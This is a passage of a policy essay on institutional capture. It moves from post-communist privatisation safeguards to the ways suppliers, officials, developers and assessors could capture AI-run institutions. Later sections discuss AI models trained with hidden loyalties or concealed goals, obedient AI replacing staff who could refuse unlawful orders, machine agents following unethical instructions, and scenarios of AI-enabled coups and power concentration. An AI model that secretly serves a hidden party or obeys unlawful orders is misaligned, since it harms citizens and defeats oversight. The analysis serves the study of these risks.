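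Cancelling a sale is riskier than running an honest auction, because a new government can use the same power against its enemies. In July 2005 a Ukrainian court ordered Pinchuk's group to return another large plant, the Nikopol ferroalloy works. Both sales may have been improper, but the new government had acted against the former president's family twice within two months. The new president, Viktor Yushchenko, had also planned to review other privatisations. He dropped the idea, but the BBC reported that the uncertainty, together with political infighting, had left many investors wary.

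Their caution was reasonable. An owner who may lose a plant after the next election has less reason to modernise it and more reason to strip its assets, as in Hoff and Stiglitz's model. Cancelling a rigged sale may not deter the next insider, because a buyer who gets caught loses little if the government refunds the purchase price.

Russia also took back companies, but the breakup of Yukos is hard to call a safeguard because it punished a political opponent and enriched a state company. In Ukraine, the court ruled on the sale itself, and the plant went to the highest bidder at a public auction. A reversal is more credible when the people who order it don't end up with the property. A short deadline for challenging a sale would also help, because honest owners would know when their ownership was secure.

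### Public data on government purchases

Ukrainian public bodies buy goods, services and building work through the online system ProZorro. According to *The Impact of the Prozorro Procurement System on the Ukrainian Economy* (Niewiadomska, 2025), civic activists and data experts created it after the 2014 revolution. Suppliers usually compete in an online auction, and anyone can look up the expected price, the bidders, the winner and any complaints. All public bodies had to use it from August 2016. The system cost less than €5 million to develop and introduce. Public purchases are worth about 15 percent of Ukraine's GDP.

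*Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder, 2019), the most careful evaluation of ProZorro's early years, compares about 25,000 large contracts under the old system with 52,000 under ProZorro. Public bodies had put all these contracts out to competitive bidding, so the study measures what ProZorro added to existing competition.

Under the old system, the final price averaged 9.4 percent below the buyer's own estimate, compared with 12.7 percent under ProZorro. After adjusting for the buyer, the type of goods and other differences, Kovalchuk and colleagues put the improvement at about 5 percentage points. That saves about 50,000 hryvnias on a contract the buyer estimated at 1 million.

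Part of the saving may not be real, because the reform also banned contracts that cost more than the estimate. Suppose nine contracts each cost 90 percent of their estimates and a tenth costs 120 percent. The average is 93 percent. If the ban removes the tenth contract from the data, the average falls to 90 percent, even though none of the other contracts costs less. When Kovalchuk and colleagues looked only at contracts that cost less than the estimate in both periods, the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

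ProZorro had no clear effect on the number of bidders. More than half of the tenders attracted only two, both before and after the reform. Contracts were ready five or six days sooner, but this may be because a new law had tightened the time limits. Tenders bunched up before each body's deadline for joining and dropped sharply after it, perhaps because some officials wanted to avoid the new system. This undermined a more convincing test, which would have compared tenders just before and just after the deadline.

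ProZorro may have done more good by opening up purchases that officials used to arrange privately. Kovalchuk and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of spending awarded through competition rose from 24.5 percent in February 2015 to 70.3 percent in July 2017. The 2015 figure covers only large contracts, so the two are not fully comparable. The Kyiv School of Economics' *The Prozorro Impact* (2022) compared prices for 40 groups of commonly bought goods and found that competitive tenders were more than 5 percent cheaper than private deals.

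These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the larger claims about ProZorro. The Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes this kind of reform, says the system had saved more than $6 billion by December 2020. That total depends on what the government would otherwise have paid, which nobody knows with much confidence. Researchers had a better test in India and Indonesia, where regions introduced electronic procurement at different times. They found no effect on the price of road building, but the quality of the work improved.

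Publishing data is also a weak defence against officials who can stop its publication. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the Ukrainian government allowed public bodies to make many purchases outside ProZorro. The war was an obvious reason to hurry, but the Kyiv School of Economics soon called for those purchases to return to competitive bidding.

### A strong opposition

In *Post-Communist Competition and State Development*, Grzymala-Busse (2004) asks why some post-communist governments created auditors who could embarrass them, when few governments want such auditors. Parties after communism had little money and few members, so they were tempted to live off the state. Grzymala-Busse argues that they limited their own freedom to do so only when they feared losing power, because their successors could then use that freedom against them.

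Suppose a ruling party can take 10 from the state if it wins the next election, but will lose 15 if a rival wins and uses the state to keep it out of power. If the party has a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect to gain 7.5 by leaving the state unprotected. With a 50 percent chance, it can expect to lose 2.5, so it would rather have an independent auditor who restrains both sides.

Grzymala-Busse argues that an opposition creates this fear only if it constantly criticises the government, could plausibly replace it and is clearly distinct from it. She measured these qualities in seven countries from 1990 to 2004. A party that all the others refuse to work with can't easily replace the government, so a high figure in the third column means a weaker opposition. The fourth column shows support for parties that mixed former communists with their former opponents, a mix that left voters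 without a clear alternative.

| Country | Questions per member of parliament each year | Seats held by parties that all others shunned | Vote for mixed parties | Oversight bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 4.42 | 0% | 3.3% | Early |
| Poland | 3.78 | 3% | 7% | Early |
| Hungary | 2.30 | 1% | 6% | Early |
| Bulgaria | 1.54 | 0.2% | 23.9% | Late |
| Czech Republic | 0.97 | 21% | 8% | Late |
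| Slovakia | 0.94 | 19% | 48.5% | Late |
| Latvia | 0.84 | 18% | 39.9% | Late |

Changes of government alone did not produce the same result. In both Poland and Bulgaria, the longest-serving governing party held office for only about a quarter of the period, yet Poland built its oversight bodies much earlier. In Bulgaria, the communists had stayed in power through the transition and the opposition was weak at the start.

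In the Czech Republic, a weak opposition let the government avoid scrutiny. Klaus's party dominated parliament in the early 1990s. The other parties refused to work with the Communists or the far-right Republicans, and the Social Democrats held only 8 percent of the seats until 1996. In 1993 the government took control of the national audit office, which could no longer choose whom to audit. Klaus didn't want a securities commission at first, perhaps because he believed in free markets, and he could go without one for so long partly because the opposition was weak.

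The evidence for strong opposition and the evidence for securities regulation therefore both rely heavily on the Czech case, which is disputed. *Re-stating Party Development in Central and Eastern Europe* (Hanley, 2008) compares Grzymala-Busse's later book with one by Conor O'Dwyer, who studied how far parties had filled the state with their supporters. Grzymala-Busse counts the Czech state among the most exploited in the region. O'Dwyer found that it grew by only 16 percent between 1993 and 2000, compared with 55 percent in Poland and 71 percent in Slovakia, and that Czech officials reported little political interference. For 1993, O'Dwyer counts 38,667 central administrators, while Grzymala-Busse's preferred source gives 132,700.

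Hanley suggests that both could be partly right, since a country can have professional officials and still lack independent bodies to watch its politicians. He also found that the difference between the two groups of countries is much less clear if the comparison of state growth stops in 1998. Causation could also run the other way, because a government that controls public money and jobs can use them to weaken its opponents.

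Frye's work on polarisation found that governments facing hostile oppositions built weaker regulators. This does not necessarily contradict Grzymala-Busse, because Frye was writing about oppositions that might overturn the whole economic system. A government has more reason to want rules that will protect it later if the opposition would only replace the people in charge, as in Poland.

### Conditions for joining the EU

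Outsiders can demand safeguards that a government would not choose for itself. From 1997 the EU pressed post-communist applicants to reform their administrations. Hungary, Slovenia and Poland had already done much of this. According to Hanley, Grzymala-Busse considers EU pressure the main reason that the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Latvia created oversight bodies at all. But the pressure came late. The Czech parliament did not pass a civil service law until April 2002, after years in which politicians had overseen privatisation with few checks.

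Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer withhold membership and has to threaten another penalty. Hungary, which joined in 2004, is the clearest test. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. Kappes (2024), in *Why the EU must trigger the Article 7(2) TEU procedure against Hungary*, accuses his government of giving public contracts to supporters and diverting EU funds to associates. If so, the EU was helping to pay for the capture it objected to. Transparency International Hungary (2023) reports that, on an index of perceived corruption, Hungary fell from 19th of 27 EU members in 2012 to last in 2022.

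The EU had few effective ways to respond until 2021, when a new rule allowed it to withhold money over breaches of the rule of law. In December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds. By July 2024 it was withholding about €20 billion in all, according to The Irish Times' *Failure by Hungary to tackle high-level corruption a ‘serious concern’* (2024). Orbán's government promised 17 anti-corruption measures, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights group, called its approach a "ticking-the-box" exercise at best. Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties groups, found that the rule of law continued to deteriorate in 2025.

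Hungarian voters removed Orbán in spring 2026. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had campaigned against corruption and made it a priority to recover the money the EU had frozen in 2022. Within months his government amended more than 100 laws and gave the country's anti-corruption authority more power. In October the EU released €4.2 billion of the frozen money, as Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports.

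Freezing the money therefore did not make Orbán's government restore the safeguards, although it may have hurt the economy enough to lose him votes. The freeze gave Magyar a reason to act quickly, but he might have passed many of the same laws anyway. The EU now faces the same problem it had after 2004, because it has released much of the money before anyone knows whether the reforms will last.

### Which safeguards come first?

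The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they limited capture. It lists open bidding and the reversal of rigged sales separately, because a government can hold an honest auction without having to reverse a rigged sale.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and an active securities regulator | One close comparison, with some support from Hungary | Before trading begins |
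| Open bidding | One sale in which the government turned down much higher offers, plus the Mexican study of auction prices | At the time of the sale |
| Strong opposition | Seven countries that fit the theory, but disputed measurements | Before the transfer, and hard to create on demand |
| Public procurement data | Many contracts, but a modest and uncertain effect on prices | Can come later |
| Outside conditions | Some success before countries joined the EU, little in Hungary afterwards | Can come later, but work best before the outsider has paid the reward |
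| Reversing rigged sales | One successful resale, with a high risk of abuse | Only after the transfer |

The timing of a safeguard matters most when a transfer happens only once. A government sells a steelworks once, so a disclosure rule that arrives five years later can't recover what the owners have moved abroad. But it buys medicines and fuel every year, so publishing the contracts can still protect future purchases. In a reply to Hanley (2008), Grzymala-Busse adds that oversight works much better when it grows up alongside a new market than when a government imposes it on officials and firms that are already established.

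The evidence that a strong opposition limits capture is weaker than the evidence for disclosure, but the other safeguards may depend on a strong opposition. Hungary built its oversight bodies early, without much outside pressure, and they did not stop Orbán once his party could change the constitution on its own.

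## Who could capture an AI-run institution, and how?

Five groups are well placed to capture an AI-run institution: its suppliers, the officials who instruct the system, the developers who train the model, whoever gets the strongest models first, and the assessors paid to check the system. The evidence about suppliers and assessors comes mostly from ordinary software. The worst scenarios involving developers and early access are still forecasts.

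| Position | Lever | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The customer can't easily leave. | Documented for security software, forecast for AI |
| Officials | They choose the system's instructions and data. | Misuse of data documented, replacement of disobedient staff forecast |
| Developer | Training shapes whose interests the model serves. | Mostly forecast |
| First user of the strongest models | They can do things that others can't yet do. | Early access documented, its use to take power forecast |
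| Assessor | Their approval lets a product into government. | Conflict of interest documented for cloud software |

### Suppliers that become hard to replace

Suppose an agency could replace its AI supplier with an equally good rival that charges $3 million a year. Moving the records and retraining staff would cost another $8 million. Switching would therefore cost $20 million in total over four years, so the current supplier can charge almost $5 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving.

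A supplier with that prospect can afford to give its product away at first. ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet, reports that Microsoft did this after President Biden asked technology companies in 2021 to help protect the government from cyberattacks. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and gave agencies its most advanced security package free for up to a year. It had tried for years to sell them this package, which cost nearly 60 percent more than the licence many of them had.

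Few agencies had taken up an earlier free trial, so this time Microsoft sent consultants to install the software and train staff. Former salespeople said they knew agencies were unlikely to undo that work when the free period ended. They also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products, which they called "redundant". The Defense Department and many civilian agencies later began paying for the upgrade.

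Microsoft replies that its only goal was to meet an urgent government request, and that agencies were free to use other suppliers. The salespeople's accounts are good evidence that the company meant to lock agencies in, but weaker evidence of capture, because the government had asked for help and probably got better security. However, one procurement scholar told ProPublica that the free services let agencies bypass competitive bidding, which normally protects the public from overpaying.

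ProPublica warned in 2026 that AI could repeat the pattern. Under agreements announced in 2025, federal agencies could use OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, warns that the cost of using AI can grow quickly. However, several AI companies made cheap offers at about the same time, so an agency can try more than one before depending on any of them.

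When these contracts come up for renewal, outsiders could check whether the price rises steeply with only one bidder. That would be a warning sign, although an improved product could also explain the increase. A sole bidder would be in much the same position as the Latin American concession holders who asked for better terms once they had no rivals.

### Officials who choose the instructions and data

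Officials can capture an AI-run institution without changing the model, because they decide what it looks for and which records it can use. Russian bankers were in a similar position when they set the conditions of auctions they intended to win.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government and police systems in different countries. One, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by facial recognition. The authorities introduced it as a convenience, but by 2022 they had used it to identify 141 people whom police detained over protests. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data did not prevent such uses, because its restrictions do not apply to law enforcement or the security services.

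Amsterdam's experience was better. The city developed a system to detect welfare fraud, and tests showed it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Outside evaluators took part in the testing, the city disclosed its pilot results, and officials dropped the system after a series of bias audits.

Outsiders usually see much less than this. Of the six systems, only Amsterdam's had reasonably full public information about its model and training data. Sania and colleagues picked systems with enough material available in English, so a typical system may be even harder to examine.

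### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025 Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched a chatbot called Diella. AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise of a country where tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he also said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. When he presented the new minister to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after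 25 minutes.

Three months later, AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025) sets out the prosecutors' case, which is that a criminal group manipulated the agency's tenders. They allege that officials:

- classified tenders as secret without good reason, so that only companies with a security clearance could bid;
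- disqualified cheaper bids for failing to meet such conditions.

Prosecutors also say that in August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion, kidnappers seized a businessman who had repeatedly appealed against AKSHI's tenders. They allegedly threatened to kill him and his family unless he withdrew his appeals.

The way Albanian officials set price limits may have made overcharging easier. They ask several companies what a job should cost and use the average as the maximum price, but the same companies can then bid for the work. Suppose a computer system costs €1 million to build, and three companies each estimate €3 million. A winning bid of €2.9 million will look like a small saving, even though the government is paying nearly three times the cost. One company that won AKSHI contracts reported a profit of almost €11 million on revenue of nearly €18 million in 2024.

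In January 2026 Rama said people would have to "wait and see", according to Koha. By August prosecutors had charged the two officials with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two owners of technology companies. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the authorities had ordered more than €40 million in assets seized, but none of the accused had been indicted.

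These allegations are unproven. They concern tenders that AKSHI ran itself, not decisions by Diella or the contracts for developing it.

As far as the public record shows, AI had done little in Albanian procurement by late 2026. In August the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. On 7 October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026). An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the target as the autumn of "next year", which could mean 2026 or 2027.

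24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message on 17 November. No published evidence shows that AI had evaluated a bid or awarded a contract by then. Diella's role in procurement so far was to present a policy that people had made.

Giving Diella real authority over tenders might not prevent the kind of rigging prosecutors describe. An AI system that can't take a bribe would still reject every company without a security clearance if officials required one, and it would still accept an inflated price limit. AKSHI also runs the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella, so its officials might be able to change the system or its records.

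Outsiders could notice much of this without inspecting the AI. They could count how many tenders officials classify as secret and how many companies bid, and check the winners' profits in their published accounts. Appeals also matter. If the kidnapping happened as prosecutors allege, somebody saw one businessman's appeals as a serious threat to the scheme.

### Leaders who no longer need their staff

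Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader who controls an AI system's instructions could also use it to replace people who might refuse an order. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to do something illegal or tell others about it. AI could remove that check if it did their work and obeyed only the leader.

Suppose a president secretly orders a benefits agency to cut off payments in towns that voted for the opposition. Carrying this out takes 200 caseworkers, and each has a 2 percent chance of telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is about 2 percent. If AI does the casework and only five people know about the order, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Real employees influence one another, so the figures would differ, but a plan that needs fewer people is easier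 to hide.

Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure to make government and military AI systems follow the law, and they do not assume that AI will obey leaders by default. But well before leaders think of seizing power, they have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, such as getting their policies carried out quickly. A war or other emergency could also lead a government to adopt a system before anyone has examined it properly.

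The hardest cases involve orders whose legality is unclear. A military AI system might be told to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for conflicts between them. A leader could then get the system to obey an order by supplying a plausible legal argument.

An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might be a stronger check than a clerk who is afraid of losing their job. Obedient AI systems can also prevent some kinds of capture. An AI system running a Soviet factory, for example, would have had no reason to sell the factory's metal cheaply to relatives. Automation could therefore reduce theft by junior officials while making abuse by their superiors easier.

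This argument is a forecast about AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it. The delegation under way in the UAE and the United States still falls well short of replacing most officials. Outsiders could track how many people must still approve a sensitive decision and whether the AI system's published rules put the law above a leader's orders.

### Developers who train the model

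A developer can influence every institution that uses its model, because training affects what the model recommends and refuses. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them. A company could deliberately train them to do this, or it could happen because nobody considered how training might skew their advice. Capture requires intent and action, so an accidental bias would not qualify, at least until the company discovered it and chose to keep it.

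American and United airlines favored their own flights by listing them first in their booking systems, but travel agents could see that order on the screen. Bias in an AI adviser could be harder to notice because each user asks a different question and sees a different answer. Outsiders could look for it by asking about pairs of nearly identical business deals, where only one deal in each pair benefits the developer. If the advice consistently differs, the developer should have to explain why.

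A more extreme possibility is that a model has a hidden loyalty and secretly serves a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems concealed their goals. But in 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception that researchers could train into a model at the time was fairly easy to discover.

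Davidson and colleagues expect hidden loyalties to become easier to create as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer employees will see how a company trains its models. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to its models and data. But detection methods should also improve, and they accept that a hidden loyalty may not stay harder to find than to create.

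### Whoever has the strongest models first

AI companies already use some models internally for months before the public can. Forethought argues that this advantage could become much larger. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to train the best models, and governments may merge rival projects for security reasons. Faster progress would also make the same delay a bigger advantage. If a year of progress at today's pace took three months, a three-month lead would put a company as far ahead as a one-year lead does now.

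Access to the strongest models could narrow within companies too. Many employees need these models for their research today, but fewer will if AI does that research. Executives or senior officials could then demand unrestricted access for themselves, perhaps by saying that it makes them more productive or that national security requires it. They could use it to plan better than their rivals, influence politicians or find weaknesses in computer systems. Davidson and colleagues think these executives or officials could, in the extreme case, use it to seize power.

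The company would know more than its rivals, as an oil firm does when it bids for the tract next to its own well, but its advantage might extend to investments, court cases and elections at the same time.

There are good reasons to doubt that any company will get so far ahead. Hadshar notes that AI may improve AI research only modestly, which would let slower companies catch up. Cheaper methods could also let more companies build leading models, and strong competition would push them to release their best ones. The main uncertainty is whether the leader can improve faster than rivals can copy its work.

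Outsiders would find it hard to tell hoarding from caution. A company may have a legitimate reason to delay a release, such as the risk that the model could help criminals. As of April 2025, companies had no obligation to tell the public what their internal models could do. Outsiders could judge a delay better if they knew when internal use began, who has unrestricted access and whether any independent group has tested the version used internally.

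### Assessors who depend on the companies they assess

In 2011 the US government created FedRAMP, a programme to check the security of the cloud services it uses. FedRAMP relied partly on outside assessors, but the companies being assessed chose and paid them. Similarly, American thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them.

ProPublica investigated FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. FedRAMP began the review in April 2020 and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how it encrypted data moving between servers. Over the next three years, FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review without getting the detail it wanted. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams.

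According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the two assessment firms Microsoft had hired both recommended the product but admitted in private that they could not get all the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully check. The other declined to answer ProPublica's questions.

FedRAMP set up a confidential channel so that assessors could raise concerns they did not want to put in their official reports. The channel helped reviewers find problems, but it also shows that FedRAMP did not fully trust those reports. The GSA, which houses the programme, denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

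Microsoft also had support from the Justice Department, which had approved GCC High in early 2020 and already used it widely. When FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, Microsoft asked the department for help, and the department's chief information officer took the company's side at a meeting that December. She joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says her hiring was unrelated to her earlier decisions.

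A new FedRAMP team examined only two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the product, with conditions, on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies already relied on it and would have suffered from a refusal. The government had let agencies use the product during the review, which made it hard to refuse authorisation after nearly five years.

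Budget and staff cuts under the Trump administration have since left FedRAMP with about two dozen employees and $10 million a year, its smallest budget in a decade. Former employees say it now does little more than rubber-stamp products. The GSA disagrees, saying oversight has become stronger. But it also says FedRAMP's role is only to give agencies the information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough. Many agencies don't have the staff to make that decision properly.

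This also affects the security of AI tools, which often run on cloud services. ProPublica's investigation does not show that assessors have approved a captured AI system, and a security review might not reveal whether a model favours its developer. Outsiders could ask who pays each assessor, how often that assessor rejects a product, and whether agencies may use the product before the review ends.

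### How power could concentrate without a coup

People in these positions could gain a great deal of power without breaking the law or removing a government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems help parties choose their candidates. In this scenario, most people have no work and vote for whoever promises the best state payments, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

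Hadshar's argument starts with labour. Today, anyone who wants to run a huge company or invade a country needs many people to cooperate. Even a billionaire can't hire and organise a million skilled workers overnight. If AI could do nearly all the work, people could buy labour much more quickly, and the richest could use it to earn more. Most other people would lose the bargaining power they get from being able to withhold their work.

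Governments might then have less reason to look after their citizens. They now benefit from a healthy and educated population because it works and pays taxes. Suppose wages provide 80 percent of a government's revenue and AI companies provide 10 percent. A policy that harms most workers will be expensive for the state, even if the companies like it. If the shares were reversed, the government would lose much more revenue by offending the companies. Citizens could still vote, but their economic role would not strengthen their political influence as much as it does now.

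People might also find it harder to understand what was happening. In one of the profile's invented scenarios, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models running on one company's technology predict that this would cause a collapse, and the public's AI advisers give the same forecast, so the president drops the idea. The companies have influenced the advice that both the government and its voters rely on, without anyone seizing power.

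Hadshar admits that the economic routes are speculative and calls the effect on public understanding the least studied part of the argument. There are also strong forces against capture. Most powerful people would lose if a smaller group took control, so politicians, rival companies and the press have reason to resist. AI could help them by making government more transparent or policies easier for citizens to compare.

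Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will eventually replace most human work. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving. She would still worry about a more moderate kind, in which some companies have a lot of political influence, but not an unprecedented amount.

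## How well does the historical comparison hold?

Privatisation and deregulation are a good guide to how insiders could gain from a fast delegation to AI, but a poorer one to how long those gains would last and how far they would spread. A government that delegates decisions usually keeps its property, and can in principle take the decisions back. But AI could also give a captor an institution that runs with very few people, which nobody had in the 1990s.

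### Where the comparison holds

An AI supplier knows more than its customers about how often its system fails and what it costs to run, just as factory managers knew more than outside bidders. Even when METR examined Anthropic's internal data, the company kept most of the best evidence out of the published report. But an agency, unlike a bidder for a Russian factory, can run the system on a few thousand cases its staff have already decided and count the mistakes before it signs anything. This requires good records and people who can judge the answers.

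Deadlines also leave less time for scrutiny in both cases. Russia gave away much of its industry in under two years, and the UAE plans to move half of its government services to agentic AI within two years. But Russia's reformers feared they would never get a second chance, whereas the UAE could miss its target without much harm.

The third similarity is that early winners can shape later rules, as Russia's oligarchs and American thrift owners did. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that established American companies already lobby for longer patents and licensing rules that keep newcomers out. A supplier may not need to lobby if agencies depend on its product, as they did on Microsoft's GCC High.

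### Decisions can move without ownership

Privatisation gave people legal ownership of existing assets, such as oil fields and nickel mines. The new owners could sell them, borrow against them or move the proceeds abroad. A company that runs a benefits office's AI system can't sell the office. It gains fees and influence for as long as the arrangement lasts, and a government that ends the contract on time doesn't have to take anyone's property.

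This should limit how much a captor can take, but it also makes capture harder to see. Ukrainians could compare the price of Kryvorizhstal with the higher bids the government had turned down. If an agency lets a supplier decide what counts as fraud, there may be no rival offer or obvious price.

There are some precedents from the 1990s for control without ownership, such as the Czech voucher funds and the Gazprom chief executive's right to manage the state's shares. Airline deregulation is also a closer match to an AI handover than the Russian auctions are, because the aircraft stayed with the same owners.

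### Cancelling a contract is only the first step

Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who decide 10,000 claims a week. It hands the work to an AI system and keeps only ten caseworkers. If it later cancels the contract, those ten can decide 1,000 claims a week, so the backlog grows by 9,000 a week. Hiring and training replacements takes six months, by which time 234,000 claims are waiting. The director has the legal right to cancel, but doing so would be foolish. If another supplier could take over in two weeks, the backlog would reach only 18,000.

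Alternatives do exist in the general market for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), an index compiled by the finance company Ramp shows that Anthropic overtook OpenAI during 2026 as the provider that the largest share of businesses paid for. This shows that a leading supplier can lose its position quickly, but not that many businesses switched providers, since they can pay for several at once and OpenAI's share levelled off rather than collapsing.

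A government AI system is harder to replace than a chatbot subscription because staff have built records, instructions and procedures around it. Delegating work to AI is easier to reverse than privatisation at first, but this advantage shrinks as experienced employees leave.

### One model, many institutions

A Russian banker who wanted 12 companies had to win 12 auctions, whereas a developer whose model serves hundreds of agencies could influence all of them with one change to how it trains that model. Carvalho (2025) adds in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that a few companies could come to supply much of the world's cognitive labour, and could then put pressure on a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access, in something like a national strike. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic, and it depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models.

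Market shares from 2025 suggest that chips may be a more lasting source of power than models. Frey puts Nvidia's share of the specialised chips used to train large language models at about 92 percent, and the Microsoft–OpenAI alliance's share of the commercial market for those models at about 70 percent. Anthropic's rise in 2026 makes the alliance's share look much less secure.

A shared model can also make bias easier to detect. Suppose a model secretly favours one company, which wins 31 percent of tenders instead of the 25 percent it deserves. At an agency with 20 tenders, the company wins about six instead of five, and nobody notices. Across 50 such agencies using the same model, it wins 310 of 1,000 tenders instead of 250, which would be very hard to explain as luck. But somebody has to collect the results from all 50 agencies and know roughly how many tenders the company should have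 won.

### The intelligence curse

The captors of the 1990s still needed workers and officials. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence, and with it much of the reason states and companies have to treat people well.

They think governments look after people partly because people can vote or rebel, and partly because, as Hadshar also argues, people work and pay taxes. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which adds $400,000 to that person's lifetime earnings. With a 30 percent tax on earnings, the government collects an extra $120,000. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $100,000 to earnings, the government collects $30,000 and loses $70,000. It may still build schools, but it can no longer count on recovering the cost through taxes.

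Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then replace more senior staff as AI improves. Governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that states also rely on citizens to staff their security forces and legal systems.

The comparison is with rentier states, which live mostly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. Many of these states neglect their people, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil because oil eventually runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries.

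Drago and Laine also propose a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. Drago and Laine would worry if other countries' budgets began to look like these. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so the measure shows how exposed a country is to the curse, not whether its government has stopped caring about people.

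Some experiments suggest captors would meet less resistance from machines than from people. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites work by Köbis and colleagues, who found that machine agents carried out fully unethical instructions substantially more often than human delegates did. People also asked for more dishonesty when they could give the machine a general goal instead of dictating each action. This supports part of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, that a leader with obedient AI has to worry about fewer people refusing orders.

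### Replies to the intelligence curse

Resource wealth doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear.

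Norway is a more hopeful example because it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study finding that countries with fairly strong democracies before they discovered oil avoided the usual political damage. They doubt that many others could copy Norway in time, but several of the countries furthest ahead in AI are already democracies, so they have part of what Norway had. The harder problem is that Norway still needed its citizens for almost everything except oil, while the AI in this argument would replace people in nearly every role.

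A government could also act before the incentive disappears. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should pass it while they still depend on their citizens. The same reasoning supports setting up a regulator before a sale. But a country that taxes AI heavily may fall behind one that doesn't, which is why Drago and Laine object to funding a basic income this way.

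Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, question the premise. They think researchers can develop AI in other directions, such as tools that make people more productive, and that attempts to automate all human work are deeply unpromising. Evidence from 2026 supports their view so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. These figures can't refute a forecast about much stronger AI, but they show that companies still need their workers.

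A different objection is that being needed seems to have protected people less in the 1990s than the theory implies. Russian companies could not run without workers, yet a few owners took most of the gains and inequality doubled. Voting rights, courts and rival politicians also affect how well people do. If these remain strong, people may keep more influence than their economic role alone would give them, but weak ones can leave people worse off long before AI replaces them.

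### What would show that the differences matter?

| Difference from the 1990s | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
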